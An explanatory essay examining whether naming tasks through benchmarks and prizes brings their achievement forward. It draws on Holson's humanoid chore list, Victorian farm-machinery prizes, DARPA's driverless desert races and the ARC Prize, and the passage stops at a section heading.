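# Do public benchmarks and named challenges speed up progress toward their own targets?

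## What it means for naming a task to bring it forward

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics often publicly name tasks that machines cannot yet do. Some publish a scored test, some hold a contest with a prize, and a few just list the tasks. Machines can often do the task soon afterwards, which raises the question of whether naming it helped.

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson posted a list of fifteen household chores, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, and promised a medal to the first team whose robot did each one. Within months one company, Physical Intelligence, had completed eleven of them, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. In a follow-up post, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Holson wrote that robots had completed nearly the whole list about fifteen months sooner than he expected. The list may not have caused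 this. The company might have taught its robots the same chores anyway, or Holson might have picked chores that robots were already close to doing.

### Benchmarks, challenges and targets

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, break it into four parts: a problem, a dataset split into training and test data, a scoring method, and a public ranking. In their example, MNIST (1998), the problem is to identify the handwritten digit in a small greyscale image, and the score is the share of images a system gets right. Current methods reach about 99.87%, and researchers regard the benchmark as solved.

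A named challenge, such as Holson's list, is a publicly stated task or contest with a condition for success and sometimes a prize. The line between challenges and benchmarks is loose, and *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) counts competitions such as RoboCup, an annual robot football tournament, as benchmarks too. In practice, the two differ in how much feedback they give. A team can run a benchmark every night and see small improvements in its score, while an attempt at Holson's door task gives only a pass or a fail.

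The target is the exact result that a benchmark or challenge specifies, such as 90% on a given test or a video of a robot turning a key in a lock. The underlying ability is the broader skill that the target is meant to represent, such as reading handwriting or being useful around a house. A system can reach the target and still lack much of the ability. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, a score by itself supports only an estimate of how the system would do on new examples from the same source. Even that estimate normally requires that the test examples played no part in building the system, that they were drawn independently from one population, and that there are enough of them. Broader conclusions, such as that machines are getting better at recognising images in general, need further evidence.

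Organisers score systems on a held-out test set, which they keep secret so that developers can't use its questions to build their systems. This has become harder because today's models are trained on so much of the internet that any published question may end up in their training data, a problem known as contamination. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme that scores models only on data their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

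Pretraining means training a model on broad data, such as text from the web or recordings of robots doing many kinds of work. Fine-tuning means training that model further on data for one particular task, which is much faster and cheaper. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) explains that the company did Holson's chores by fine-tuning a general robot model it already had, with under nine hours of new data for most of them. A blog post could plausibly prompt a company to collect nine hours of data for a chore, but it is much less plausible that one prompted the pretraining, which serves a great many tasks at once.

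### Two dates for one task

Naming a task brings it forward if somebody does it earlier than anyone would have had nobody named it. The effect of naming is the gap between the date somebody did the task and the date somebody would have done it in the counterfactual, the imagined course of events in which nobody named it.

Once Holson had posted his list, nobody could observe how robotics would have stood in late 2025 without it. All causal claims about single events have this problem, and the usual solution is to compare many named tasks with many similar tasks that nobody named. This comparison is difficult for AI tasks for two reasons. First, people do not choose at random which tasks to name, so named tasks may differ from unnamed ones before any work begins (a selection effect). Second, unnamed tasks tend to leave no record. If no one has asked for a robot that can peel an orange, a laboratory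 whose robot could do it has little reason to film it, and an outsider will wrongly conclude that the task is unsolved.

That last difficulty requires distinguishing two senses of "done". The capability date is when a competent team could first reach the target with modest effort. The demonstration date is when someone first publicly reaches it, which can never be earlier than the capability date. Holson ran into the gap between the two while he was still writing his list, when he remarked that the easiest door task might already have happened without his seeing it.

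Write *C* for the capability date, *D* for the demonstration date and *L* for the lag between them, so that *D* = *C* + *L*. Mark the course of events with naming by 1 and the course without it by 0. The effect of naming on the demonstration date then splits in two:

*D*₀ − *D*₁ = (*C*₀ − *C*₁) + (*L*₀ − *L*₁)

The term with the *C*s measures how much earlier the capability arrived because naming the task led people to invent methods, build hardware or gather data sooner than they otherwise would have. The term with the *L*s measures the waiting time that naming removed.

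A task can be possible long before anyone demonstrates it. Suppose that from January 2021 any good robotics team could have taught a robot to lace a boot in a few weeks, but nobody tried because nobody would pay for it. In January 2022 a magazine announces a boot-lacing challenge, and in March 2022 a team posts a video of a robot doing it. Without the challenge, a shoe manufacturer would have been the first to do it, in January 2024. Naming the task therefore cut the lag between capability and demonstration from 36 months to 14, which brought the demonstration forward by 22 months. It didn't bring the capability forward, since the task was already possible in January 2021.

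Readers of the magazine see neither of those figures, only that a robot managed the task two months after the challenge, and many will conclude that the challenge produced a new skill. If the shoe manufacturer had instead been ready in April 2022, readers would still see two months, but naming the task would have brought it forward by one month rather than 22. How soon a task is completed after someone names it is therefore, on its own, almost no guide to how much the naming sped it up. Conversely, a challenge that takes fifteen years to meet looks like a failure, although the task might have taken thirty without it.

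Which figure is relevant depends on what is being forecast. The magazine should count heavily in a forecast of when a boot-lacing video will appear, but not at all in a forecast of what robots will be able to do.

The capability date is imprecise, since "modest effort" could mean a week or a season, and nobody observes it directly. Researchers can still estimate it afterwards from how a team succeeded. If a few people succeeded in a few weeks using only year-old methods, the capability date was about a year earlier. If they needed five years and a new kind of sensor, the task was named well before the field could do it, and the challenge at least had time to shape the research.

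### Three explanations of a quick success

When a task is solved soon after someone names it, the naming may have led to the solution, the task might have been solved anyway through general progress, or the person who named it may have chosen a task that was already close to being solved.

Naming a task could bring it forward by drawing money and people to it, giving them a score to train on, or prompting someone to try it. If it did, teams should have started after the announcement and be able to say that they started because of it. They should also have gathered data for the exact target. The strongest evidence would be that their systems do better on the named task than on neighbouring tasks of similar difficulty that nobody named. Physical Intelligence leaves little doubt that its engineers took on chores from Holson's list to see how many they could manage, but their motive does not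 establish why they succeeded.

If general progress produced the capability, the main components should predate the challenge, or at least have been made for wider purposes, and the same system should handle unnamed tasks at about the same time. Physical Intelligence had released a general-purpose robot model in April 2025, five months before Holson's post. The company also fine-tuned a model without its robot pretraining, and that model completed none of the chores. Both facts are evidence that the capability came from general progress, whatever prompted the demonstration.

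*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines a larger set of tasks, 60 benchmarks for language models. It found 29 of them saturated, meaning that the best models scored so close together, near the highest level anyone had reached, that the benchmark could no longer distinguish them. If developers reached those scores by training on the published questions, benchmarks with secret questions should last longer. Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that they do, but found that older benchmarks were more often saturated than newer ones. These findings are only weak evidence that general progress caused the saturation. Only four of the 60 benchmarks kept their questions private, and older benchmarks have had more years of people working on them as well as more years of general progress. Comparing secret and public questions also can't show whether publicity draws effort,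 because benchmarks of both kinds are equally famous.

There is good reason to suspect that people name tasks that are already close to being solved. *Targeting the Benchmark* (Schlangen 2020) says that tasks in language research are normally meant to be restricted enough for current methods to manage, yet hard enough to be interesting. Holson told Scientific American that his list was partly a challenge and partly a prediction of what someone would soon be able to do. To test whether this explains quick success, one would look at the best results on the day of the announcement, any near misses before it, and what the person naming the task expected. Holson chose chores that he thought would take up to about a year and a half, so his choice of close tasks can explain success within that time, but not success in as little as three months.

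These explanations can all be true, because each concerns a different part of the timeline. General progress largely sets the capability date, and the choice of task determines how close to that date the announcement falls. Naming the task may then shorten the wait for a demonstration, and in some cases it may also make the capability date earlier. The useful question in any given case is how many months each factor contributed.

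### Where shared scoring came from

AI researchers adopted public scoring because their funders had stopped believing their claims, not to speed up progress. Senior language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered an earlier period in which DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded work without asking for any particular result. Laboratories showed their progress in small demonstrations, and one researcher recalled the performance metric as "Oh my God it does that? No machine ever did that before."

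The engineer John Pierce attacked work in speech recognition and machine translation as glamour without performance, and funding then became scarce. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, credits Charles Wayne with reviving it in the mid-1980s by putting evaluation at the centre, and thinks no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes the result, the Common Task Framework, as driven mainly by Wayne at DARPA and Fred Jelinek at IBM. Everyone worked on the same narrowly defined problem with the same public training data, and the organisers scored each system on data it had not seen. Freiesleben and Zezulka trace many of the framework's principles to Bill Highleyman's 1959 thesis on handwritten characters. Highleyman posted his data to other researchers.

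In the early speech recognition tests, laboratories had to agree on many details before their scores could be compared. Pallett's *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* recorded those details for the National Bureau of Standards, NIST's forerunner. In March 1987, BBN reported results on 100 sentences from four speakers. About a month later, Carnegie Mellon University reported results on a different 100 sentences from ten speakers. The laboratories had no agreed scoring software and counted words differently. BBN's system treated "San Diego" as two words, while the common word list treated it as one. The Bureau wrote standard scoring software in time for the October meeting. In June 1988, it tested every system on the same 300 sentences and held back other recordings for later tests. When researchers noticed that eight of the twelve test speakers also appeared in material that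 laboratories might train on, they drew up a standard training set of 72 other speakers.

All of this showed whether a system had improved. The stronger claim, that shared scoring makes systems improve sooner, came later and has eminent supporters. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, describes public benchmarks as shared goals that coordinate researchers' efforts. Moritz Hardt, in *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls it undeniable that benchmarks have driven progress and points to ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark central to the field's advances in the 2010s. The claim is plausible because a common score lets every laboratory see whose idea worked and copy it. But computers also became much faster in those years, and we can't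 observe how the field would have progressed without ImageNet. Hardt grants that the success of benchmarks is more an observation made in hindsight than a scientific lesson.

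## What economists have found about prizes, medals and publicity

Governments and learned societies offered prizes for inventions long before benchmarks existed, but economists have little evidence on whether those prizes sped up innovation. A review by Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022), *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?*, found only one study, on English farm machinery, that tried to establish whether prizes announced in advance cause more innovation.

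### How an announced target could draw effort

Inventors take a risk when they choose what to work on. Buyers may not want the invention, it may be impossible to make, and even a working machine may not convince anyone. When a respected body announces a target, inventors learn that somebody wants the invention, believes it is possible and will test it in public. This reduces the risk of working on the problem, even for inventors who never enter the contest.

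The announcement also promises recognition, which a winner can use to sell machines or attract investors. This prospect attracts competitors, who invest money in their attempts. Teams competing for the $10 million Ansari X Prize for suborbital spaceflight invested over $100 million, according to Challenge Works' *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* (2026). Challenge Works designs prizes for a living, so it has an interest in finding that they work, but it concedes that few studies have shown convincingly that the innovations would not have happened without a prize. Kudymowa and colleagues guess that a typical large prize attracts between two and ten times its cash value in private money.

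Heavy spending doesn't prove that anything arrived sooner. Some of the X Prize teams might have built spacecraft without the prize. Teams in a race also tend to duplicate one another's work and keep their findings secret. The economist Brian Wright included these drawbacks in his 1983 comparison of prizes, patents and research contracts.

### A century of farm machinery contests

The Royal Agricultural Society of England held a show almost every year from 1839, and usually published a list of prizes a year ahead. In 1856, it offered £500 for a steam cultivator that could economically replace the plough or the spade. Engineers tested the entries, often on working farms, and the judges withheld a prize if no machine was good enough.

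Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, collected the records of 98 shows up to 1939, with 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards. They sorted the machines into twelve categories, such as ploughs and harvesting machinery, and matched them to British patents. They checked whether a category attracted more entries and patents in years when the society had announced more prizes for it, allowing for the category's own trend and for changes that affected all categories at once.

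They also counted renewed patents, because many patents are worthless. Between 1853 and 1880, an inventor had to pay £50 by the end of the third year to keep a patent in force, and inventors paid for only 26% to 33% of patents. Renewal is therefore a rough sign that somebody thought the invention was valuable.

A simple comparison of this kind could still mislead, because the society might have offered prizes where progress was already under way. One example is its gold medal for a machine that binds sheaves of corn. In 1876 a representative of the society visited an exhibition in Philadelphia and noted that the American Cyrus McCormick's harvesting machines could already bind corn automatically. In 1877 the judges withheld the medal because no entry, including McCormick's, worked well enough, and in 1878 they gave it to an improved McCormick machine. The medal may have sped up the improvement,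 but the target was already nearly met before the contest.

From 1856 to 1872, however, the society chose its prize categories on a fixed three-year cycle, which it had set up in 1855 because it had more entrants than it could test. The cycle covered implements for tillage and drainage, then machines for cultivating and harvesting crops, then machines for preparing crops for market and food for cattle. Each group had its turn whether or not its inventors were close to a breakthrough, and in 1868 the society's own journal carried a complaint that improvements might have to wait two years. The period is valuable to economists because inventions are unlikely to have followed the same three-year cycle by themselves, so comparing a category's prize years with its other years removes much of the selection effect.

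The table gives the main estimates from Brunt and colleagues. Each row shows the change associated with a change in the announced prizes, without adjusting for whether the society offered money and medals together.

| Change in announced prizes | Entries, 1839–1939 | Entries, 1856–72 | Patents, 1856–72 | Renewed patents, 1856–72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much prize money | +7% | +12% | under +1% | no clear effect |
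| One more medal of any kind | +12% | no clear effect | +8% | +18% |
| One more gold medal | +53% | +144% | +16% | +23% |

The largest effects are on entries, which are the weakest evidence of new technology. Exhibitors brought around 400,000 implements to the shows and entered only a few per cent of them in the contests, so some of the extra entries may have been existing machines that their makers would otherwise have only displayed. For those machines, in the terms used for the boot-lacing robot, the prizes would have shortened the lag before a demonstration without changing the capability date.

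Patents are better evidence that prizes produced new machines, but the patent results are more fragile. The announced prizes had no detectable effect on the number of patents over the whole century, or from 1853 to 1880. An effect appears only in the rotation years, where the estimates use 159 observations, each covering one category in one year. If the society had favoured fast-moving fields when it was free to choose, prizes would have looked more effective outside the rotation, which is the opposite of this result. Brunt and colleagues suggest that the rotation worked better because it gave inventors longer notice. Another possibility is that the society, when free to choose, aimed at lagging fields, where slow progress could have hidden a real effect. It offered six of its sixteen gold medals for harvesting machinery, where English machines were far behind American ones.

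Even if the rotation estimates are right, they imply a modest acceleration. If a category advanced in proportion to its renewed patents, the 18% increase from an extra medal would let inventors do a normal year's work in about ten months.

The timing of patents could also exaggerate the effect. Inventors who knew the cycle might have held a machine back until its category was due for a prize, in which case the prize delayed the invention rather than prompting it. The law also encouraged exhibitors to file around the date of a show, because an 1851 act let them display an unpatented invention without losing their rights if they applied for a patent within six months. The estimates could also understate the effect, because they leave out inventions that nobody patented and patents that inventors filed in other years.

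### Medals against money

The society's cash prizes were small. Among winning machines with a recorded price, the average prize was £9.70, while a single machine cost £30.25 on average. In 1848 the manufacturers all said that even a winner did not recover the expense and lost time. They still took part because the society's approval was good advertising.

The pattern of entries fits this explanation. Doubling the number of cash prizes raised entries by 23% when the average value stayed the same. Raising the average value slightly lowered entries when the number of prizes stayed the same. Inventors seem to have wanted to win a prize but to have cared little about its value.

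It is harder to show that gold medals worked better than money, because the society often offered extra money in the same categories. When Brunt and colleagues control for the money, the estimated increases in entries fall from 53% and 144% to roughly 22% and 11%, and neither is distinguishable from zero. The estimates are large again in versions that control for the previous year's total number of entries instead of for each individual year. The estimated effect of a gold medal on patents in the rotation years falls less, from 16% to 12%. But the society announced only sixteen gold medals in a century, and it used them selectively. The rotation decided which group of machines came up, but probably not which machine deserved a gold medal, so these estimates are more vulnerable to the selection effect than the others.

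Kudymowa and colleagues also conclude that prestige is a stronger incentive than cash. That is probably right for prizes the size of the agricultural society's. The evidence is much weaker for a million-dollar prize, which could pay for work that a small team could not otherwise afford.

### New effort and redirected effort

Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012) conclude that prizes boosted innovation partly, but not entirely, by redirecting inventors' effort from other work. A prize for reapers, for example, might draw inventors away from ploughs.

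In the 2011 working paper's data, 705 people entered contests during the rotation years. Of these, 454 entered more than once, and only 95 of those changed category. The estimated odds of an entrant switching were about one and a half times as high when the society offered a gold medal in a category, but there were too few switchers to measure the effect precisely, and it could easily have been zero.

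An extra gold medal was associated with a 36% increase in renewed patents among inventors who never entered the contests. These inventors could not win the medal, but the announcement may have signalled to them that the field was worth entering. They may also have been more anxious to patent what they already had because more rivals were entering the field. Brunt and colleagues say they cannot separate the two explanations.

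Redirected effort matters as much as new effort in a forecast of when a named target will be met, since either can bring the date forward. But it matters much less in a forecast of the whole field, because the neighbouring tasks that people abandoned will be solved later.

### Publicity after the invention

The Crystal Palace exhibition of 1851 attracted six million visitors to London, and its juries awarded prizes to exhibits. In *Prizes, Publicity and Patents*, Moser and Nicholas (2013) used United States patents to show that patenting in the prize-winning technologies rose by 40% after 1851, relative to those of other exhibits. The increase remained after they allowed for earlier trends in each technology and for patent quality.

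They also compared the prize-winners with technologies that had appeared on the front page of Scientific American. From this, they suggested that publicity for a promising field was an important part of how the prizes worked. This fits the behaviour of the farm inventors who responded to a medal they were not competing for.

The juries rewarded machines that already existed, so their prizes cannot have caused the winning inventions. The study can therefore show that public attention draws inventors towards a field, which is one step in the argument for announced targets, but not that announcing an unsolved problem gets it solved sooner. Even the effect of attention is uncertain, because expert jurors may have recognised which technologies were about to take off, and past trends would not reveal that. The closest parallel in AI is the period after the first success on a benchmark, when other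 laboratories see that the task is possible and rush to work on it.

### The case against prizes

The economic historian Zorina Khan thinks supporters of prizes have relied on anecdotes. *Prestige and Profit* (Khan, 2017) examines the Royal Society of Arts, which began in London in 1754 and published yearly lists of the inventions it wanted. Between 1754 and 1782 the society proposed nearly six thousand awards and paid only about a third of them. Many of its targets attracted nobody. It offered several hundred pounds for growing hemp in the American colonies from 1760 to 1766 and received no applications, even after improving the terms. It also offered a gold medal for a cheap, portable version of an astronomical instrument from 1782 until it gave up in 1819.

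The society refused to reward patented inventions and made winners give up any claim to a patent, so anyone with a valuable machine had to choose between a prize and a patent. John Morris, a carpenter from Greenwich, won twenty guineas for an improved window shutter but turned the money down and took out a patent. Bryan Donkin, a vice-president of the society, accepted its gold medals for two minor instruments but patented his major inventions in printing and textiles. Khan calls this adverse selection, because the contest mainly attracted people whose inventions were worth less than the prize.

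In a sample of about 2,500 awards, fewer than 15% were for patentable inventions. The society's wealthy members steered it towards their own interests, and more than half of the money it paid out up to 1782 went to the fine arts. Its committees understood industry poorly. In 1795 they were offering prizes for spinning wheels, decades after manufacturers had mechanised spinning.

Khan also found that fields in which the society gave medals later produced fewer patents than fields in which it gave cash. This is weaker evidence than the individual cases because the comparison leaves out inventions that won no prize, and because the difference nearly disappears after controlling for whether the winning item was patentable.

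The agricultural society let inventors compete for prizes and still keep their patents, which probably explains much of the difference between Khan's conclusion and that of Brunt and colleagues. But prizes can work badly for other reasons. Khan's *Going for Gold* (2013) found that prize-winners at American industrial fairs between 1837 and 1874 were wealthier than patentees in general, and that the awards were unrelated to an invention's commercial success.

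Khan is just as sceptical about the most famous prize, Parliament's 1714 offer of up to £20,000 for a way of finding a ship's longitude. Challenge Works credits the offer with critical advances in navigation. John Harrison solved the problem in the 1750s, after decades of work. Khan objects that the prize was never paid out, and that modern sponsors have copied it without examining its unhappy history. But Brunt and colleagues record a partial payment in 1773, after a bitter dispute. Burton and Nicholas (2017), in *Prizes, Patents and the Search for Longitude*, studied the inventors of marine chronometers, the accurate clocks that solved the problem. Khan reads their results as showing that the payments had little connection with patenting or with the number of people who entered the trade.

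A badly run prize could still have brought the solution forward, since inventors responded to the offer before they knew how the authorities would behave. But Harrison's solution came about forty years after the offer, and nobody knows how long it would have taken without the prize, so the case is weak evidence either way.

### From farm machinery to software

AI contests are mostly more like the agricultural society's contests than those of the Royal Society of Arts. A company that comes top of a public benchmark can usually keep its model and sell it, so it has little reason to hold back its best work. Recognition should work well in AI too, because most customers can't judge a language model for themselves, just as Victorian farmers couldn't judge a steam engine from a catalogue.

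A Victorian manufacturer had to build a machine, take it to the show and perhaps wait for the harvest, while a software developer can often run a published test in an afternoon. When an attempt takes so little time and effort, somebody will probably make one soon even without a prize, so a prize can shorten the delay less. Robot tasks are closer to the Victorian case, since a team still needs hardware, recordings and someone to reset the room.

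An AI system's success at one task also owes much to general pretraining, whereas a better reaper came from work on reapers. A medal for AI, like Holson's list of chores, is therefore more likely to prompt fine-tuning than pretraining.

Patents and benchmark scores also measure different things. The agricultural study counted patents for improvements of any kind within a category, so its percentages cannot be converted into months saved on one exact target. However, the society tested reapers by reaping with them, so its target was closer to the underlying ability than a benchmark score often is.

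Economists have run experiments on modern contests. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2016) used random assignment to study how 2,796 contestants in 774 software contests responded to competition. Graff Zivin and Lyons, in *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, randomly varied whether a contest paid $15,000 to a single winner or split it among ten. Such experiments can help an organiser design a contest, but they do not show how soon someone would have solved the problem without one. The organisers of the best-known AI prizes, such as the desert race for driverless cars and the ARC Prize for puzzle-solving programs, announced their targets in advance, as the agricultural society did. However, they chose those targets deliberately rather than by rotation, so researchers cannot use rotation to separate the effect of the prize from the choice of problem.

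## Two prizes in AI: the desert race and the ARC puzzles

Without a rotation to exploit, people usually judge an AI prize by whether progress was faster after the announcement than before it. This assumes that the earlier pace would otherwise have continued, and it requires a record from before the announcement, which most challenges lack. DARPA's driverless desert race has almost no such record. The ARC Prize has a four-year record, but general AI models improved enormously while the contest was running.

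### 142 miles of desert

The US Congress had set a goal of making a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. DARPA responded with a $1 million prize, which it announced in July 2002, according to *Managing Innovation Prizes in Government* (Kay, 2011). The prize would go to the vehicle that drove itself across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in the shortest time, provided it took less than ten hours.

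According to DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004), a small number of research groups were working on driving over difficult ground before the race. Their methods needed so much computing that the prototypes often moved very slowly, and the researchers expected faster computers to solve that later. DARPA wanted speeds of 15 to 20 miles an hour straight away, but it made navigation easier by giving each team a file of closely spaced points along the route about two hours before the start. The vehicle had to find drivable ground between the points and avoid obstacles, but it did not have to plan a route across the desert.

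The race took place on 13 March 2004. Of the 15 vehicles that qualified, two withdrew and four got no farther than the starting area, one because its brakes locked. Another vehicle flipped at its first right-angled turn. Carnegie Mellon University's Red Team went farthest, getting stuck on a bank of earth after 7.4 miles.

DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race in October 2005. Five vehicles finished, four of them within the time limit, and Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in just under seven hours. In the third race, the Urban Challenge of 2007, vehicles had to drive among other traffic on a 55-mile course. MIT News reported six finishers. The table combines these results with entrant figures from Kay and DARPA.

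| Race | Prize money | Applicants | Finalists | Course | Finishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | $1 million | 106 | 15 | 142 miles, desert | 0 |
| October 2005 | $2 million | 195 | 23 | 132 miles, desert | 5 |
| November 2007 | $3.5 million, for the top three | 89 | 11 | 55 miles, traffic | 6 |

### From 7 miles to 132

In its report to Congress on the second race, DARPA (2006) credited the competition with taking vehicles from 5% of the route to the finish line in 19 months. But both races took place after the announcement, so there is no earlier pace to compare this with.

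Although 160 of the 195 applicants in 2005 were new, the improvement did not come only from new teams. DARPA's two reports list eleven teams that reached the final in both years, and all eleven went farther the second time. Their median distance rose from 1.2 miles to 26. Team ENSCO, whose vehicle had flipped after 0.2 miles the first time, went 81 miles. These teams kept going and qualified again, so they probably improved more than the ones that dropped out.

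Counting finishers makes progress look more sudden than it was. Suppose a vehicle makes a fatal mistake at random, once every *m* miles on average. Its chance of completing 132 miles is then *e*^(−132/*m*). Going from one fatal mistake every 50 miles to one every 190 makes the vehicle roughly four times as reliable and raises its chance of finishing from about 7% to about 50%. All the earlier work that took it from 7 miles between mistakes to 50 would hardly have shown in the number of finishers.

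The 2004 and 2005 routes also differed, and a team's first attempt tends to fail because of simple mistakes. In 2004, one vehicle stopped on a hill because its software did not apply enough throttle. Some of the improvement by 2005 must have come from fixing faults like this, which any team would have done after a first serious run, with or without a prize.

### What the winners built

Stanford formed its team in July 2004, a month after DARPA announced the second race, and the team eventually had about 50 people. They fitted a diesel Volkswagen Touareg with laser range finders, a camera, radar, satellite positioning and six ordinary Pentium computers, three of which ran the race software (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, *Stanley*, 2006). DARPA had told entrants that a standard four-wheel-drive pickup could physically manage the course, so the team treated the race as a software problem.

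Much of the software was also built on known ideas. The method Stanley used to estimate its own position and speed dated from 1997, and its overall design resembled one from 1998. The new work was in driving fast. Thrun and colleagues explain that the need for speed had made many classical off-road techniques unsuitable. Stanley's lasers could measure the ground only about 25 metres ahead, too short a distance for a car at speed on gravel. The team therefore had the car use ground that its lasers had just found to be flat as examples of what drivable ground looked like. The car used these examples to find similar ground much farther away in the camera image, and it kept updating them as the light and the surface changed.

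The team took five months to get a first complete system running and about ten more to win. That is far more than the "modest effort" that defines a capability date, so that date had not yet arrived in the summer of 2004. But the parts were on sale and many of the methods were published, so a well-funded team could probably have done the same work a year or two earlier if someone had asked for it.

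The clearest example of new technology from the contest is a sensor. Team DAD, which entered the first two races, built a spinning unit with 64 lasers for its 2005 vehicle, so that one device could map the ground in every direction. The vehicle covered only 26 miles, but Velodyne, the company behind it, turned the unit into a product. Vision Systems Design reported that five of the six finishers in 2007 used it to detect obstacles. Better computers alone would not have produced that sensor. Somebody might still have built one for another customer, but the race gave this inventor a reason to build it and a deadline.

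### What the races cost and caused

DARPA spent about $7.8 million running the 2005 race, plus the $2 million prize. Kay puts the total for 2007 at $24 million, half for running the race and paying the prizes, and half for development money for selected teams. These figures exclude what the teams and their sponsors spent, and the time of the more than a thousand people in the 2005 semi-finals.

DARPA argued in 2004 that if it had not held the races, much progress on fast off-road driving would have been doubtful "without substantial new investment". This claim is weaker than it seems, because it compares the races with doing nothing. A fairer comparison would be with spending the same $10 million on research contracts, but DARPA did not estimate what that would have achieved. Kay notes that the races were only a small share of DARPA's research in this area, so some progress would have continued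 without them.

Outside assessments add little. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Innovation Inducement Prizes* mostly repeated DARPA's own conclusion that the programme had met its goals. Nearly a decade later, Gallo (2018), in *Federal Prize Competitions*, still found limited information on whether federal prizes spur innovation.

The third race was nearly a test of whether the money mattered. In 2006, Congress let DARPA's authority to pay prizes lapse. A Princeton team that was about to apply posted a notice, PAVE's *Eleven Teams Receive Track A Grants, Prize Authority Revoked*, saying that the winners would now get trophies and wondering how many teams would still enter. *R&D, DARPA style* (Kash, 2007) reported that officials later found a way to restore the cash. Only 89 teams applied, against 195 for the race before. But driving in traffic was a much harder task,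 and DARPA had also offered eleven teams up to $1 million each in advance, which may have discouraged the rest. Any of these changes could have caused the drop. The cause of the earlier rise from 106 to 195 is just as unclear, and Communications of the ACM credited both the doubled prize and the publicity from the first race.

The races probably brought a fast desert crossing forward by a year or more. Existing research had other goals, the winning team formed in order to enter, and at least one important component came out of the contest. The evidence that the races served their larger purpose is much weaker. The armed forces fell far short of the goal Congress had set for 2015, and a commercial taxi service took far longer than one would have expected from the races. Five years after the Urban Challenge, Berger and Rumpe (2014), in *Autonomous Driving*, reviewed the finalists' later research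 and still saw a need for more work, especially in software engineering, before a mass-market car could drive itself safely in towns.

A chart in DARPA's 2004 report, which plots the difficulty of navigation against speed, shows a fair comparison task. Traditional research was working towards vehicles that could cross complicated ground slowly with no list of points to follow, while the race encouraged faster driving with such a list. If vehicles improved as much at slow, unguided driving between 2002 and 2005 as they did at fast, guided driving, then better computers and sensors deserve most of the credit. The comparison would be imperfect because the race may have drawn researchers away from the slower problem, which would exaggerate the race's effect, or given them useful tools, which would hide it.

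### Coloured grids

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later ARC-AGI) in 2019 alongside his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that a high score on a familiar task proves little, because developers can achieve it by giving a system enough practice or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new tasks, given what it already knows and how much experience it has had. Testing it therefore requires problems that nobody could have prepared for.

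Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one published example, the first grid is black with scattered green squares, some of which form closed loops. The second grid is the same except that the black areas inside the loops have turned yellow. The solver then sees a new grid of green squares and must produce the whole second grid, with every square correct. Other puzzles have different rules, such as continuing a pattern or moving a shape until it hits a wall.

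People find these puzzles easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the first version's hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and that between them they solved every one.

The ARC puzzles were very hard for computers. The first public contest, in 2020, had a small prize, and the winning program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written grid operations. The best contest score rose to about 30% by 2023 and about 33% by early 2024. General-purpose language models did far worse. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024.

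### The prize of June 2024

In June 2024, Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched the ARC Prize, which offered more than $1 million. The largest share was for the first team to reach 85% on the hidden puzzles. Winners had to publish their code. Entries had to run on modest hardware with no internet connection, which ruled out the big commercial models.

ARC Prize announced a new best score of 39% on 21 June, ten days after the launch, and a score above 40% by 19 July. When the contest closed in November, the best entry had reached 55.5%. The best score rose by about 13 percentage points in the four years before the prize and by about 22 in the five months after its launch. Nobody reached 85%, so the main award went unclaimed.

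The ARC result seems to be better evidence than anything from the desert race, because the task stayed the same, the questions were hidden, and there was a record from before the prize was announced. But the 22-point gain overstates how much sooner the capability arrived because of the prize.

Much of the capability already existed. The best program in 2020 solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles, but the organisers later found that the entries together had solved 49%. Methods for about half the test therefore existed four years before anyone combined them well. Within a week of the launch, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, also got 50% on a public set of the puzzles using GPT-4o, a general model that OpenAI had released a month earlier. He had the model write thousands of short programs for each puzzle and kept those that gave the right answer on the examples. The method,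 which he had spent about six days on, scored a little over 40% on hidden puzzles. The publicity prompted him to try and brought the demonstration forward, but the capability had arrived with GPT-4o or earlier.

General progress in AI also helped the contestants. The team that won the top award for 2024 started with a small open language model that Nvidia released in August, two months after the contest launched. They fine-tuned it on ARC puzzles, then trained it a little further on each new puzzle's own examples before it produced an answer. This last step, called test-time training, was the most important technique of the contest. Earlier ARC competitors had already been developing it, and the prize encouraged more people to use it. But if the same prize had been offered in 2021, the same people would have had a much worse model to start from.

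Some later entries make it easier to separate the two causes because they used no general model. CompressARC, which received one of ARC Prize's paper awards for 2025, learns from a single puzzle with no pretraining or outside data. It solved roughly 20% to 34% of the first version's puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model solved about 45% with a network of about 7 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. A typical language model has thousands of times as many. Neither result can have come from the growth of commercial AI. Both are good evidence that a named target can lead researchers to new methods, although both systems scored below 10% on the harder second version of the test.

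### The general models arrive

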